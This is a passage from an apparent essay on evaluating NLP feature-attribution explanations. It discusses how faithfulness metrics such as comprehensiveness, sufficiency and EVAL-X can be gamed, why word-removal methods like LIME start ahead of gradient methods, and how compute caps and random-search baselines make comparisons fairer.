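Zhou and Shah argue that any metric defines an explainer, the one that maximises it, and that any explainer defines a metric, which is closeness to its output. Calling one a definition and the other an evaluation is therefore a matter of habit. On this view, optimising the metric directly is the right way to produce an explanation, and LIME is a slow approximation of the result.

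The other reading treats the score as a proxy for what the model relies on in ordinary text. By Goodhart's law, a proxy can stop tracking its target when it is optimised. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test texts. Their method works because a model can distinguish between a rationale alone, the text without its rationale and the intact text. If the model answers normally on the rationale alone and on the intact text, but returns a different class when the rationale is removed, its comprehensiveness rises even though its behaviour on real text is unchanged.

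They also inflated scores on EVAL-X, a metric designed to prevent such exploits by scoring rationales with a separate model trained on texts with words removed. An explanation can still score well by encoding the label in which words it highlights. For example, a crude method could highlight the first word for "positive" and the last for "negative".

For most uses, it seems right to treat the score as a proxy. Someone who wants to know which deletions would change this model's output most can use the search result directly, because the search looks for those deletions. But people who read highlights usually want to know about the intact text, and for that purpose the score depends on how the model treats fragments.

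Hase and colleagues take a position in between and accept optimising once the model has trained on stripped texts. Their own search starts from ten random sets of words, tries small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves. On BoolQ it beat LIME for both kinds of model, but the comprehensiveness it reached fell from 72.8 points for ordinary models to 47.8 for models trained on stripped texts. Requiring this training is sensible where the developer can do it, but it doesn't solve the problem of texts whose cues only make sense by contrast with another class.

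### Why removal methods start ahead

Whichever reading is right, methods that remove words have an advantage over methods that don't. Leave-one-out runs the model on every version of the text with one word missing, so its results include the first point of every possible perturbation curve. LIME runs the model on hundreds or thousands of versions with random words removed. The beam search runs it on the same texts that the test will use to score the method. Gradient methods use only the intact text and estimate the effect of removing words by extrapolating from tiny changes.

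The advantage is legitimate, since the model's responses to missing words are real information about the model. But when LIME beats gradients on a deletion test, it does so partly because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words deleted, as Ju and colleagues and Pham and colleagues found when they changed the operator. Tests that don't remove words can favour a method in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a metric that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Integrated gradients passes it trivially, because its formula guarantees the sum.

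Comparisons can at least limit the advantage of methods that search by capping their compute. Hase and colleagues capped most methods at 1,000 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes together. Under that cap, random search, which chooses the best of many random sets of words, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Any new method that searches should therefore beat random search with the same number of passes. It should also be tested on something it didn't optimize, such as whether it finds a planted cue.
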